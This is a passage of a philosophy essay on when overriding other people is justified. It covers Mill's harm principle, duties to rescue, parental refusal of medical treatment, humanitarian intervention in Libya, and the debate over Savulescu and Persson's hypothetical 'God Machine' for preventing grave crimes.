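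Mill's own reply to moralism is that a majority is an unreliable judge of purely personal conduct. It usually consults its own tastes, so it is about as likely to be wrong as right, whereas in judging how people should treat one another, its members are at least judging their own interests. Mill's example is Spain, where the law allowed only Catholic public worship and most people sincerely thought any other kind impious. Legislators can act only on what they believe to be immoral, and the Spanish legislators had no doubts, so the example is a problem even for Moore, who would say that he wants to prohibit only what really is immoral.

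Raz argued instead that coercion is too blunt a way to promote morality, because a criminal penalty interferes with far more of a person's life than the repugnant choice it targets. That is true of prison, but electronic tagging can interfere less. The English footballer Jermaine Pennant played top-division matches with a tag under his sock while serving part of a sentence for drunk driving.

In practice the two sides often recommend the same laws. Devlin thought the law should tolerate homosexual sex in private even though he considered it immoral, while Moore sees nothing immoral to tolerate. Moore also points out that banning prostitution raises its price and draws in organised crime. Some moralists appeal to harm as well. Simmonds (1998), in *Law and morality*, records the argument that conduct which harms nobody at first may eventually lower a whole society's morals and so do diffuse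 damage. That prediction needs evidence. Mill thought society could bear such indirect injuries for the sake of freedom.

### The man at the pond

In Peter Singer's well-known example, a man passes a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. He could wade in and pull her out, getting only his trousers wet, but he walks on. It is not obvious whether he has harmed her or merely failed to be benevolent.

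Mill says that society may rightfully compel people to save a life or to protect the defenceless from ill-usage, and hold them responsible if they don't, because a person can cause evil by inaction as well as by action. But he treats making people answer for evil they fail to prevent as the exception, and wants it done much more cautiously than making them answer for evil they do.

Legal systems disagree about whether people must rescue strangers. In France, anyone who deliberately fails to help a person in danger, when he could do so without risk to himself or others, faces up to five years in prison and a fine of €75,000. In Germany, he faces up to a year in prison or a fine, and in 2017 a court in Essen fined three people who had walked past an elderly man lying unconscious in the lobby of a bank. Courts in England and most American states recognise no general duty to rescue a stranger.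 If a child were drowning, her father would have to help, as would a lifeguard on duty or whoever pushed her in, but a passer-by would not. In 1898 New Hampshire's highest court remarked that a man who fails to rescue a baby from a railway track may be a "moral monster" but owes no damages. Vermont is one of the few states that punish failure to rescue, with a fine of at most $100.

Opponents of a duty to rescue say that the passer-by leaves the child no worse off than if he had stayed at home. Feinberg's supporters would compare what happened to the child with what would have happened if he had done his duty. That comparison shows a large setback, but it assumes that he had a duty. The definition of harm therefore can't settle whether he had one, because an omission harms someone only if it is wrongful, and the two sides disagree about whether this one is.

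Thomas Macaulay, who drafted a penal code for British India in the 1830s, gave the best-known argument against such a duty. He imagined a patient in Meerut who will die without an operation that only one surgeon in India, hundreds of miles away in Calcutta, can perform. Macaulay thought it absurd to punish the surgeon for not making the journey, and doubted that anyone could draw a line between him and the man at the pond. The French and German laws draw a rough line by exempting people for whom helping would be dangerous. The German law also exempts people when helping would be more than could reasonably be expected of them. This line is vague, but we punish careless driving even though the line between careful and careless driving is also vague.

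There are also practical objections. If thirty people watch the child drown, it is hard to say whether to prosecute all thirty, and a witness may keep quiet to avoid incriminating himself. The law may also be unnecessary. The American law professor David Hyman found in 2006 that documented rescues in the United States outnumbered documented failures to rescue by hundreds to one, although most states don't punish failure to rescue. This suggests that such a law would save few lives but also burden few people. On balance it seems justified for rescues as easy as this one, since the man can save the child's life by getting his trousers wet.

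Punishing him afterwards doesn't help this child. Suppose the pond is deep and a second passer-by can't swim. There is a rowing boat on the bank, but its owner refuses to lend it. She takes it anyway. The owner wasn't attacking anyone, but most people would think she was justified in overriding him, although she should pay for any damage to the boat. It would be different if she had to break the owner's legs to get the boat.

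### Holding the father's arm

The neighbour who stops a father beating his son has more latitude than the woman with the boat, because the father is the one doing the harm. But any force the neighbour uses must be necessary and proportionate. Force is necessary only if no gentler option would work, so if a shout would stop the father, the neighbour should shout. Even necessary force can be out of proportion to the harm it prevents. If the neighbour could prevent a slap only by pushing the father downstairs, he should let the slap happen.

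The father can't complain about being held, because what he is doing has made him what philosophers call *liable*, which means that a certain amount of harm would not wrong him. His mother, standing in the doorway, isn't liable. If the neighbour has to knock her over to reach the boy, he needs a much stronger justification than he needs for grabbing the father.

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone liable. Suppose somebody has drugged the father, and he is attacking the boy with no control over what he does. Jeff McMahan holds that liability requires some responsibility for the threat, so the father isn't liable. Judith Jarvis Thomson held that the father is liable simply because he would otherwise violate the boy's right not to be killed. Both would let the neighbour hold the father's arm, since that is a small thing to impose on anyone for a child's sake. If the neighbour could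 save the boy's life only by killing the father, Thomson would allow it but McMahan would not.

The neighbour can also be mistaken. In an English case from the 1980s, a man called Mason saw a youth rob a woman, caught him and knocked him to the ground. Gladstone Williams arrived too late to see the robbery, thought Mason was assaulting the youth, and punched him. The Court of Appeal quashed Williams's conviction because the jury should have judged him on the facts as he honestly believed them. That may be the right rule for punishment, but Mason had done nothing to make himself liable to a punch, so a person who overrides someone by honest mistake can wrong him without deserving punishment.

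Not everyone wants protection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jeannie Suk's work on domestic abuse in New York County, where orders meant to protect a woman from her partner could force them to separate even if she didn't want to. Suk calls this "state-imposed de facto divorce". She doesn't object to punishing abuse, but argues that when the state overrides the man for the woman's sake, it may override her too. A small child can't say whether he wants protection, so somebody else, usually his parents, must judge that for him. This is a problem when his parents are the people he may need protection from.

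### When parents refuse treatment

American courts and doctors often say that the state may overrule parents when their decision is against the child's best interests. Diekema (2004), in *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment*, argues that courts and doctors usually apply a different standard in practice, and that parents shouldn't always be expected to do what is best for a child. For example, he puts his own children at some risk whenever he drives them to a coffee shop for his morning coffee. Parents also don't have to pay for college, although it would be in most children's interests. Parents have to balance the interests of several children, and they usually know those children better than a judge does.

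Diekema would let the state intervene only to prevent serious harm. He sets out eight conditions, all of which must hold before the state forces treatment on a child:

1. The parents' refusal puts the child at significant risk of serious harm.
2. The harm is imminent, so action can't wait.
3. The refused treatment is necessary to prevent the harm.
4. It is of proven efficacy.
5. It doesn't itself put the child at significant risk of serious harm, and its balance of benefits over burdens is significantly better than that of the parents' choice.
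6. No other option would prevent serious harm while intruding less on the parents and being more acceptable to them.
7. The state would intervene in all similar cases.
8. Most parents would agree that the intervention was reasonable.

If Jehovah's Witnesses refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life, the case usually meets all eight conditions, although the second and sixth require doctors to look for a bloodless alternative if there is time. Condition 7 makes the parents' reasons irrelevant, so a father who refuses because he fears contaminated blood should get the same answer as one who refuses on religious grounds. The conditions also limit what the state may do once it intervenes. If a child has a deep, dirty wound and no immunity to tetanus, doctors may give him a tetanus vaccine over his parents' objections, but they may not also give him the chickenpox vaccine.

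Colin Newmark's case is much harder. His parents, who were Christian Scientists in Delaware, refused chemotherapy for the young boy's Burkitt's lymphoma that offered him less than a 40 per cent chance of survival. The Delaware Supreme Court sided with them because the treatment was so dangerous and so unlikely to work. Diekema thinks the court asked the right question, which falls under condition 5, but accepts that one could disagree with its answer. Disagreement is certainly reasonable, because that chance was a great deal to give up when the boy was certain to die without treatment, and condition 5 includes no rule for weighing it against months of toxic treatment.

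Religious parents may object to the whole calculation. Diekema complains that the best-interests standard doesn't settle whose view of a child's good should prevail, since parents who believe that a transfusion will cost their son his salvation think they are protecting him. But the same parents would deny that refusing the transfusion is the more serious harm. Under Condition 8, the answer depends on what most parents would accept, and therefore on most parents' views about the afterlife. This may be unavoidable, because a court can find out whether a child is bleeding to death but has no way to find out whether a transfusion would damn him.

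Taylor objects that Diekema can't derive his threshold from Mill, as he seems to want to. The harm principle doesn't require harm to be serious. On her reading of Mill, the state may step in when a harm comes from a breach of duty, and parents have demanding duties to their children. Mill's scheme for compulsory schooling supports her, because it fines fathers whose children are in no imminent danger. Diekema could answer that he is discussing only medical treatment, and that forcing drugs into a child is more drastic than sending him to school. That is a good reason for a high threshold, but it doesn't come from Mill's principle.

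Archard, Cave and Brierley (2023), in *How should we decide how to treat the child*, defend the best interests standard against a threshold of "significant harm", on ethical, legal and clinical grounds. The choice of standard may affect how courts rule. *The Effects of Introducing a Harm Threshold for Medical Treatment Decisions* compares court decisions from several countries in 14 cases where parents refused treatment that was not meant to save life. The courts overruled the parents in 12 cases, and in the other two they applied a harm threshold. Fourteen cases are too few to show much, however, and how a threshold is defined can matter more than what it is called. In one of the two exceptions, a German court let deaf parents refuse a cochlear implant for their child, partly because the child would have had to spend many hours away from the family learning to speak. A Dutch court might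 have ordered the implant, because the Dutch threshold allows judges to consider only the child's health.

A doctor who thinks the conditions are met still can't act on her own authority. *Reconsidering Inducing Immunity?* argues that overriding parents is legitimate only if child-protection agencies, courts or other government institutions are involved. But a doctor can also threaten to call them, and if the frightened parents give in, no judge hears the case. Bioethics Today's *Parental Reasons, Ethical Responses*, which draws on the experience of hospital ethics consultants, reports that clinicians sometimes make this threat over refusals well below the accepted threshold.

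### Armed intervention

Governments can also harm the people in their care, but no higher authority can overrule a government as a court can overrule a parent. In 1994 the United Nations had troops in Rwanda and warnings of genocide, but the Security Council refused to take the action needed to stop it. Five years later NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without the Council's approval. In response to the argument that followed, Canada set up the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty. *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001), the commission's report, proposed that every state is responsible for protecting its own people, and that other states take on this responsibility if that state is unable or unwilling to do so.

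Military action requires a just cause, which the commission limits to large-scale loss of life or large-scale ethnic cleansing. Either may be under way or imminent, and the loss of life may result from neglect or from the collapse of the state as well as from deliberate killing. Four further conditions apply:

- *Right intention*: the primary purpose must be to halt or avert suffering, whatever other motives the intervening states have.
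- *Last resort*: they must have explored every non-military option and have reasonable grounds for thinking that lesser measures would not have succeeded.
- *Proportional means*: the scale, duration and intensity must be the minimum needed to protect people.
- *Reasonable prospects*: there must be a reasonable chance of success, and acting must be unlikely to do more harm than not acting.

The intervening states must also have the right authority. They should ask the Security Council first, and its permanent members should not use their vetoes unless their own vital interests are at stake. If the Council fails to act, the states may go to the General Assembly, or a regional organisation may act and seek the Council's approval afterwards.

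Diekema's conditions don't mention the state's motives, but the commission has reason to care about them. A boy whose neighbour holds back his father's arm is just as safe if the neighbour acts out of spite, but the neighbour's part is over in a minute. An army has to decide every day for months what to bomb and when to stop, and those decisions will depend on what its government is trying to achieve. Bombing also kills people who have done nothing to make themselves liable, so it is important that it ends when the people it was meant to protect are safe.

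At the UN World Summit in 2005, governments accepted a narrower version, limited to genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They said they were prepared to act through the Security Council, case by case, if peaceful means were inadequate and a state was manifestly failing to protect its people. A famine caused by incompetence alone could meet the commission's threshold but would not normally meet the summit's. The summit also left out the commission's four further conditions and its limit on the veto.

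### Libya, 2011

In February 2011 security forces in Libya fired on people protesting against Muammar Gaddafi, and the protests became an armed revolt. The Security Council imposed sanctions and referred Libya to the International Criminal Court. By mid-March Gaddafi's army was closing in on Benghazi, the main rebel city, and he had promised to show its defenders no mercy. On 17 March the Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but ruled out a foreign occupation. Ten members voted in favour and five abstained, including Russia, China and Germany. Air strikes began two days later and stopped the army outside the city.

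If the bombing had ended there, it would have looked much like the neighbour holding the father's arm. But it went on until the end of October, by which time the rebels had taken the country and killed Gaddafi.

The operation had the right authority at the start, and probably a just cause. In 2016 a committee of the British House of Commons concluded that the evidence didn't support the claim that Gaddafi would have massacred Benghazi's civilians. But the commission allows states to act on anticipated harm, and governments had to decide while an army was at the edge of the city. The commission also asks the Council to seek adequate verification of the facts, and the committee found that the British government had not done enough to verify them.

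The bombing is harder to justify as a last resort in its later months. In April the African Union proposed a ceasefire and talks. Gaddafi said he accepted, the rebels refused because the plan left him in power, and the bombing continued. His acceptance may well have been insincere, but the last-resort condition means little unless it applies throughout an intervention.

Right intention is the most disputed condition. In April the leaders of the United States, Britain and France wrote that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that they couldn't imagine a future for Libya with him in power. The commission had said that the objective should be "protection of a population, not defeat of a state". Defenders of the operation reply that civilians would never have been safe while Gaddafi ruled, just as the boy is not safe if his father will start again when the neighbour goes home.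 This argument is serious, but accepting it would turn almost any operation to protect civilians into a war to replace their government.

The pilots seem to have taken care. A UN inquiry confirmed 60 civilian deaths in the strikes it investigated and credited NATO with trying to avoid them. The aftermath was much worse, as rival militias divided the country and a second civil war began in 2014. The commission had listed rebuilding as a duty of intervening states, but those that bombed Libya did little of it. Nobody knows whether Libya would have fared better if Gaddafi had crushed the revolt.

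Some of the states that abstained complained that NATO had gone far beyond what the Council authorised. They could not stop the bombing because the resolution had no end date, and the United States, Britain and France could each veto a new resolution to end it. In November 2011 Brazil proposed that the Council monitor how states carry out such mandates, under the name "responsibility while protecting". The proposal addressed the weakest part of most of these standards, as the last column of the table shows.

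| Standard | Trigger | Evidence | Means | Who decides | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill's harm principle | Harm to others | Definite damage, or a definite risk of it | Law or public opinion, unless control would do more harm | Society | Nobody named |
| Feinberg's principles | A wrongful setback to another's interests, or serious offence | A prohibition would probably work | Criminal law, if nothing equally effective costs less | The legislature | Nobody named |
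| Legal moralism | Wrongdoing, harmful or not | For Devlin, strong common belief; for Moore, that the act really is wrong | Criminal law, unless privacy, liberty or side effects outweigh the wrong | The legislature | Nobody named |
| French and German rescue laws | Failure to help a person in danger when helping is safe | Proof at a criminal trial | Fine or prison afterwards | A criminal court | An appeal court |
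| Defence of another person | An attack by someone liable to be stopped | In English criminal law, an honest belief | Necessary and proportionate force | Whoever is there | A criminal court |
| Diekema's conditions | Significant, imminent risk of serious harm to a child | Expert consensus that the treatment works | The least intrusive effective treatment | The state, usually through a court | Nobody named; in practice, a higher court |
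| The 2001 commission | Large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing | Adequate verification of the facts | The minimum force needed, as a last resort | The Security Council; failing that, the General Assembly or a regional body | Nobody, except that the Council may approve regional action afterwards |
| The 2005 World Summit | Four crimes that a state manifestly fails to prevent | Judged case by case | Peaceful means first, then collective action | The Security Council | Nobody named |

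## Removing the ability to do serious wrong: the God Machine

In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, Savulescu and Persson (2012) imagined a computer, the God Machine, that monitors everyone's mental states and can change them within nanoseconds without the person noticing. It intervenes only to prevent grossly immoral acts such as murder, torture and rape. It can do so without anyone else being present, whereas a neighbour must be in the house to hold a father's arm. It also avoids the civilian deaths that would probably result if an air force bombed an army to protect civilians.

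Suppose Martin is standing in his business partner's kitchen with a knife and is about to decide to kill him. The God Machine makes Martin change his mind, or forget the whole idea. If he were only about to cheat on his taxes, it would leave him alone. Martin is able to break the law against killing his partner, but the machine makes the killing itself impossible.

The two philosophers doubt that anyone will ever build such a machine. They ask whether anything justifies the dislike most people feel when they hear about it, since the same people are glad when the police foil a terrorist attack. In 2016 they added an elected assembly to review the machine, along with permanent lists of acts it must prevent or allow.

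### The argument

Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, were replying to John Harris, a British bioethicist who had criticised their work for years. They hold that interfering with people's freedom is bad in itself and can be justified only if it prevents something worse. Their argument seems to be this:

1. It is bad to interfere with people's freedom.
2. Murder, torture and rape are much worse than losing the freedom to commit them.
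3. The machine interferes only to prevent acts as bad as these.
4. Interference is justified if it prevents something worse.
5. Therefore the machine is justified.

They need the fourth premise but don't state it. Even if interference is justified *only* when it prevents something worse, preventing something worse may not be enough to justify it. The fourth premise also needs the condition that applied to the neighbour, that nothing gentler would work.

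Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, doubts that the proviso holds for war, terrorism and climate change, the dangers that made Savulescu and Persson want to improve human morality. He thinks we would do more good by changing the institutions that reward selfish and short-sighted behaviour than by altering people's brains. That may well be true of climate change. But no reform has ever ended murder, so the machine would still save some people whom gentler measures would not.

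### The freedom to fall

Harris disputes the second premise because he thinks we would lose much more than the freedom to commit a few crimes. *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (Harris, 2010) had already drawn this objection from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says that he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that if nobody could fall, nobody could choose to be good, since there is no virtue in doing what you must. On this view, the machine takes that choice from everyone, including the great majority who would never have killed anybody.

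Savulescu and Persson reply with a kind of case that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt invented in 1969. Suppose Anna discovers that Martin has been stealing from her and is furious, but thinks it over and decides to go to the police. Unknown to her, a mechanism in her brain would have forced her to make that decision if she had been about to decide on something seriously wrong, but it never operates. Anna decides for the same reasons as someone without the mechanism, so it is hard to see why she should get less credit. Her responsibility seems to depend on what actually led to her decision, and the mechanism played no part in that.

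Harris compared Anna's position to that of a man sitting in a room who doesn't know the door is locked. Persson and Savulescu agree that the man isn't free to leave, but they think he stays freely if he stays because he wants to. Suppose he wonders whether the door is locked but doesn't bother to check. It would be odd if whether he stays freely depended on a fact he has freely chosen not to find out.

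Harris also complained, wrongly, that this would refute the principle that "ought" implies "can", meaning that people have a duty to do only what they are able to do. The man who ought to stay in the room can stay in it, and Anna can go to the police. They have no alternative, but the principle doesn't require one.

Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, replied with better examples. Suppose you are proud of your passport and like knowing that you could travel, but you never try to, and the government has secretly cancelled it. Or a seriously ill woman keeps a lethal dose of painkillers in case her life becomes unbearable, and somebody swaps them for sugar pills. She dies naturally without ever trying to take them. Harris thinks it would be absurd to say that neither you nor the woman has lost anything.

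Harris is right about that, and Frankfurt's cases don't answer him. They show that a person can deserve credit without having an alternative, but Harris had said earlier that "The issue is not praiseworthiness; it is liberty". Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, suggests that for Harris a moral agent's choices must not only be free but also make a difference to what happens. Under the machine, Martin's partner will be alive tomorrow whatever Martin decides.

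But the passport and the painkillers help Harris's case partly because people have a right to travel and, many would say, to choose when to die, whereas nobody has a right to stab his business partner. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes Savulescu and Persson, who point out that we aren't free to commit serious crimes even now, and say that the absence of victims would outweigh any further loss of freedom. Harris's examples are therefore a good argument against a machine that prevents many kinds of act, but a much weaker one against a machine that prevents only murder, torture and rape.

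People who know about the machine may also lose the ability to deliberate about the acts it prevents. Pugh cites Aristotle's view that we deliberate only about what we believe to be in our power. The man in the locked room deliberates normally because he doesn't know about the lock, but the machine couldn't be kept secret if an elected assembly reviewed it. Once Anna knows that she can't kill Martin, she can't seriously consider killing him, and so can't take credit for deciding against it. This seems a small loss, since most people never seriously consider murder and we don't think less of them for that.

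### The kind master

Harris also compares living under the machine to selling oneself into slavery. Persson and Savulescu think it is more like accepting the laws of a decent state, which restrict everyone's freedom a little without enslaving anyone.

Sparrow thinks the comparison with slavery is closer than that. He borrows an example from Philip Pettit, who holds that people are free only if they are not dominated, meaning that no one has unchecked power to interfere with them. Pettit imagines a slave whose master could thwart any of his plans but happens to be kind and never does. Most people would say the slave is still not free. Similarly, a machine that can stop Anna from murdering Martin could also be used to change what she wants in other ways. It dominates her even if it never acts on her, and Sparrow concludes that taking away her freedom to fall takes away her freedom altogether.

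"Altogether" is too strong. Any country's army could lock up its citizens tomorrow, but they aren't slaves as long as the army answers to them. Freedom under the machine likewise depends on who controls it and whether anybody can check them. If the computer simply follows its lists, it is not much like a master, so Anna's masters, if she has any, are the people who write the lists and maintain the machine. Savulescu and Persson's third premise is that the machine interferes only with terrible acts. The kind master could make a similar promise to his slave, but it would do little for the slave's freedom if nobody could hold him to it.

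Harris doubts that even the God Machine's builders could control it. He argues that any machine able to make such moral distinctions would have to think for itself, and might reach monstrous conclusions. For example, it might decide that sight and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, and engineer all future children to have neither. That example is far-fetched, but a much smaller error, such as misunderstanding what counts as torture, might be enough to make the machine dangerous.

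The machine also reads everybody's mind constantly. Persson and Savulescu observe that billions of people are comfortable with a God who knows their every thought, and nobody accuses him of violating their privacy. They think this suggests there may be no right to privacy at all. But believers don't think a government built God or could get access to what he knows. A woman who doesn't mind God knowing that she once wished her sister dead may still mind very much if a technician could look it up.

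### Little Alex

In Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*, the state gives a violent young man called Alex aversion therapy that makes him nauseous whenever he is about to hurt anyone. The prison chaplain protests that Alex can no longer make moral choices. The philosopher Michael Hauskeller, who named the "Little Alex" problem after the character, admits that it is hard to see how a world without evil could be worse than one in which people are free to do evil and do it. He still defends the view that it could be, which is the most direct way to reject the second premise.

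Pugh, following John McMillan, replies that the chaplain has misdescribed the treatment. Alex can still choose to hit someone, but he feels too sick to do it, so he has lost his freedom of action. To take away his freedom of choice, the state would have to change his emotions or motives so that he never decided to hit anyone.

This is a fair point about Alex, but it doesn't apply to the God Machine. The machine acts when someone is about to make a decision or has just made one, so it interferes with the choice itself. The chaplain's protest may therefore be right about Martin even if it is wrong about Alex.

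But some of what horrifies readers about Alex's treatment has nothing to do with choice. The treatment also makes him ill when he hears Beethoven and leaves him unable to defend himself when his former victims beat him up. The God Machine has no such side effects, and if it had been running, it would have stopped Alex from raping or murdering anyone.

The main difficulty for Hauskeller is that the freedom to do evil may be valuable to the person who has it, but other people suffer when it is used to harm them. Persson and Savulescu quote Ivan Karamazov, who describes a couple who abuse their small daughter. Ivan has heard that people couldn't know good and evil unless such abuse were allowed, and asks why they should know it if it requires so much suffering. Harris worries that people under the machine couldn't learn from their moral mistakes. But they could still learn from lying, stealing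 and cheating on their taxes, and whatever else a torturer might learn doesn't justify the child's suffering.

David DeGrazia, another defender of moral enhancement, adds that good behaviour matters a great deal even when it isn't free. Someone who agrees with Hauskeller might reply that he is comparing whole worlds, and that a world in which nobody can do serious wrong lacks something important however happy its people are. That may be true, but most people would find it hard to explain this to the girl, and I see no reason why her suffering should count for less than the freedom of the people who caused it.

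### What happens inside Martin's head

*Objections to the God machine thought experiment and what they reveal* (2020) questions whether the machine's interventions make sense on the usual philosophical view of intentional action, which explains what someone does intentionally by what he wants and believes. Martin hates his partner, wants the insurance money and believes a knife would get it for him. The machine then changes his decision, and he puts the knife down. If his hatred, desires and beliefs haven't changed, nothing in his mind explains why.

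He will probably also pick the knife up again. His reasons for killing his partner haven't changed, so he may reach the same decision a minute later, and the machine will have to change it each time. To prevent this, it could remove his hatred or his desire for the money, or make him believe he will get caught. Each of these would make his behaviour intelligible again, but would alter much more than one decision. If it makes him forget the plan instead, he will be in somebody else's kitchen at night with a knife in his hand and no idea how he got there.

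This is a problem for the third premise, which makes the machine's work sound more precise than it could be, but it doesn't show that the machine is unjustified. People sometimes drop a plan without knowing why, and a gap in Martin's memory is a small loss compared with his partner's life. Someone who wants to hurt people every day would lose more, because the machine would have to interrupt him constantly or give him a different character. After enough changes of either kind, it would be hard to say that he was still running his own life.

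The same paper doubts that anyone under the machine could be justified in praising people for not committing terrible crimes. Frankfurt's case suggests that Anna deserves credit if the mechanism in her brain stayed idle. But the mechanism works without her noticing, so neither she nor anyone else can tell whether it intervened. For all she knows, she decided to kill Martin on Tuesday and has been law-abiding since Wednesday only because of the machine.

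### Preventing bad acts and improving motives

Putting down the knife doesn't make Martin a better person. Persson and Savulescu accept this, and say that the machine isn't a form of moral enhancement, because it doesn't make anyone more motivated to do what is right.

Thomas Douglas originally defined a moral enhancement as something we can reasonably expect to give a person better motives, taken together, than she would otherwise have had. His *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* (2011) widened this to "motives or behaviour". The wider definition would seem to include the God Machine. It would also include a gas that puts an attacker to sleep halfway through an assault, which Sparrow says nobody would call moral enhancement. It seems better to keep the term for changes in motives.

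Douglas gives the example of James, a judge who grew up in a racist environment. James knows that, because of his upbringing, he still tends to recommend harsher sentences for African-American defendants. If a drug would reduce this bias, he could take it and become a fairer judge. Harris would rather James corrected his false beliefs about race, since Harris thinks prejudice usually rests on such beliefs. Douglas replies that some racial aversion seems to have little to do with beliefs, and that we can sometimes treat an emotion directly even when it does rest on a false belief. For example, people can get over a fear of spiders through gradual exposure without changing their minds about whether spiders are dangerous.

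A drug that makes people kinder in general is harder to find. Oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and in bonding between couples, once looked promising. In one experiment, people who inhaled it trusted a partner with significantly more money than people who inhaled a placebo, but a larger study in 2020 did not find the effect overall. Savulescu and Persson's 2012 paper also describes an experiment in which Carsten De Dreu and colleagues asked people whether they would sacrifice one person to save several. Those who had taken oxytocin were more willing to sacrifice someone of another race than someone of their own, while those who had taken a placebo showed no significant difference. If oxytocin does make people kinder, it may do so mainly toward their own group, which would not help prevent genocide.

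If benevolence means wishing others well for their own sake, only improving someone's motives can make them benevolent. The machine does Martin's partner enormous good, but Martin wishes him as much harm as before. The machine's builders may be benevolent toward the people it helps, but they have imposed at most decent conduct on Martin, as the neighbour did when he held the father's arm.

Not every pleasant feeling is benevolence either. Sparrow points out that ecstasy makes people feel compassion and whisky can make them brave, but neither makes them better people, because the feelings don't depend on who needs compassion or what is worth being brave about. Persson and Savulescu agree that sympathy has to respond to reasons, and say they want to increase people's capacity to feel it when somebody is suffering. If a drug did that for Martin, his concern for his partner would be benevolence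 even though a drug had caused it, since people who are kind because of their genes or upbringing didn't choose those causes either.

Sparrow thinks it matters how the change comes about. A parent who teaches a child to be kind talks to her, and in principle owes her an answer if she disagrees, whereas someone who drugs her just acts on her brain. This difference is a good reason to object to drugging people without their consent, but a much less persuasive reason to think the resulting kindness isn't real.

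### Compulsory, voluntary or covert

Nobody overrides James if he asks for his drug. Douglas claims only that people may enhance themselves, and admits that few might want to. In one survey about nineteen traits that drugs might improve, people were least willing to enhance their empathy and kindness. A man who enjoys hurting people is presumably even less likely to volunteer.

In 2008 Persson and Savulescu argued that science is making it possible for smaller and smaller groups to kill millions, for example with a genetically engineered strain of smallpox, and that in a large enough population somebody will want to. They concluded that if moral enhancements ever became safe and effective, there would be strong reasons to require everyone to use them. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they added that traditional moral education probably won't be enough to prevent such a disaster.

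Harris accuses them of quietly retreating since then. In 2008 they wanted to *ensure* that nobody used such a weapon, but by 2016 they were writing mainly about improving motivation. This is a real problem, because if one person can release the virus, a drug that makes almost everyone more sympathetic won't prevent it. The argument from catastrophe therefore supports the God Machine more strongly than it supports compulsory drugs. The machine would also change the minds of only a few people, whereas a compulsory drug would affect everyone, including billions who were never going to hurt anybody.

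The philosopher Vojin Rakić argued in 2014 that moral enhancement should be voluntary. He agrees with Persson and Savulescu, against Harris, that people often know what is right and don't do it, and that more knowledge alone won't solve this. But he thinks they are wrong to assume that humanity must survive whatever it has to give up, including its freedom. Governments could encourage people to enhance themselves without forcing them. This would respect people like James, but it wouldn't stop the man with the smallpox, who will decline any offer. Rakić has to accept a somewhat greater risk of catastrophe to leave everyone free to refuse. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much greater the risk is, which nobody knows.

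Parker Crutchfield, an American bioethicist, took the opposite view in 2019, arguing that *if* moral enhancement should be compulsory, it should also be covert, so that people don't know they are receiving it. He treats a compulsory programme as a matter of public health and argues that a covert one better serves the values that should govern public health, including liberty, equality and autonomy. For example, an open programme would have to find people who refuse and force them to take part, whereas a covert one could put something in the water supply and leave everybody to get on with their lives.

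A covert programme would avoid forcing people to act against their expressed will only by denying them the chance to express it. The secrecy would also make mistakes hard to correct. If the drug made people more sympathetic to their own race and less so to others, as oxytocin may, they wouldn't know that anything had changed them and would have no reason to complain. Doctors couldn't look for side effects, and voters couldn't remove the officials responsible. Since Crutchfield's conclusion is conditional, a reader who finds it unacceptable can treat his argument as a reason to reject compulsory enhancement.

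The God Machine is covert in a different way, because everyone may know that it exists but nobody knows when it has acted on them. Unlike the man at Mill's bridge, Martin can't complain afterwards, because he doesn't know that anything has happened to him.

### Who writes the lists

Harris asked how anyone would regulate, challenge or review the machine, as people can with the laws of a liberal democracy. Persson and Savulescu replied that a democratically elected assembly could review it regularly. The assembly would decide which borderline acts the machine should prevent. If people started committing some permitted act more often, the case for preventing it would grow stronger.

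The rule about frequency, which is meant for borderline acts, weakens the third premise because an act doesn't become worse for each victim when it becomes more common. If a wave of burglaries were enough to put burglary on the list, the machine would be preventing something much less serious than murder. *Objections to the God machine thought experiment and what they reveal* also warns of a slippery slope. The rule would make it easy to start down it, because once the machine had ended murder, people would notice the worst of the remaining crimes.

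Persson and Savulescu propose a partial safeguard against this. Some acts would be permanently forbidden, such as killing or torturing innocent people who haven't consented, and others would be permanently allowed. They give no examples of permanently allowed acts, though criticising the machine would be an obvious one. If members of the assembly were about to remove an act from either list, the machine would interfere with their decision.

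They defend this limit on democracy by pointing out that democracies make mistakes, and say that Germany democratically elected Hitler in 1933. In fact, his party had won the most seats but no majority, and President Hindenburg appointed him chancellor. But parliament did then vote to let his government make laws without it, while Communist deputies were in prison or in hiding. So there is good reason to think that an assembly should not have the power to decide some things.

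Persson and Savulescu don't say who should write the permanent lists. An earlier assembly would be just as fallible as the later ones it binds, and if a group of experts wrote them, somebody would have to choose the experts. Sparrow raises a similar problem about moral enhancement in general. If human beings are too immoral to be trusted with their existing technology, it is hard to see why we should trust them with a technology for changing one another's minds. And a society with institutions good enough to make moral enhancement safe might not need it.

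One answer is that the lists can be permanent only if they are very short. An assembly that can never legalise torture loses little if the ban is right, and mistakenly banning torture is much less frightening than mistakenly permitting it. This is persuasive, but even a short list needs interpreting. The pilots who bombed Libya in 2011 must have known they might kill innocent civilians. A machine that applied the ban on killing innocent people literally might have grounded the pilots, though it would also have stopped Gaddafi's soldiers. If the list makes an exception for accidents of war, somebody has to decide how far the exception extends, and different populations would want different exceptions.

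The way the machine protects the lists makes this worse. Germany's 1949 constitution also contains principles that parliament can't amend, including human dignity and democracy. If parliament tries, the Constitutional Court can strike the amendment down, but it has to publish its reasons, and members of parliament can go on saying that the court is wrong. Under the God Machine, any member who was about to vote to change the permanent lists would change her mind. The assembly might therefore support the lists unanimously for a hundred years, and this would be no evidence that the lists were right.

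The machine could protect the lists without doing this. It could ignore a forbidden amendment and leave the members' minds alone, and it could publish a record of every intervention, so that Martin would find out what had happened in the kitchen. These changes would partly answer Sparrow, because people could see how the machine used its power and argue about it. But people would still need a way to act on what they found. If the assembly can switch the machine off, a future majority can remove the ban on torture that way, but if it can't, a mistake in the lists will last as long as the machine does.

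## How an observer could tell whether an override is benevolent

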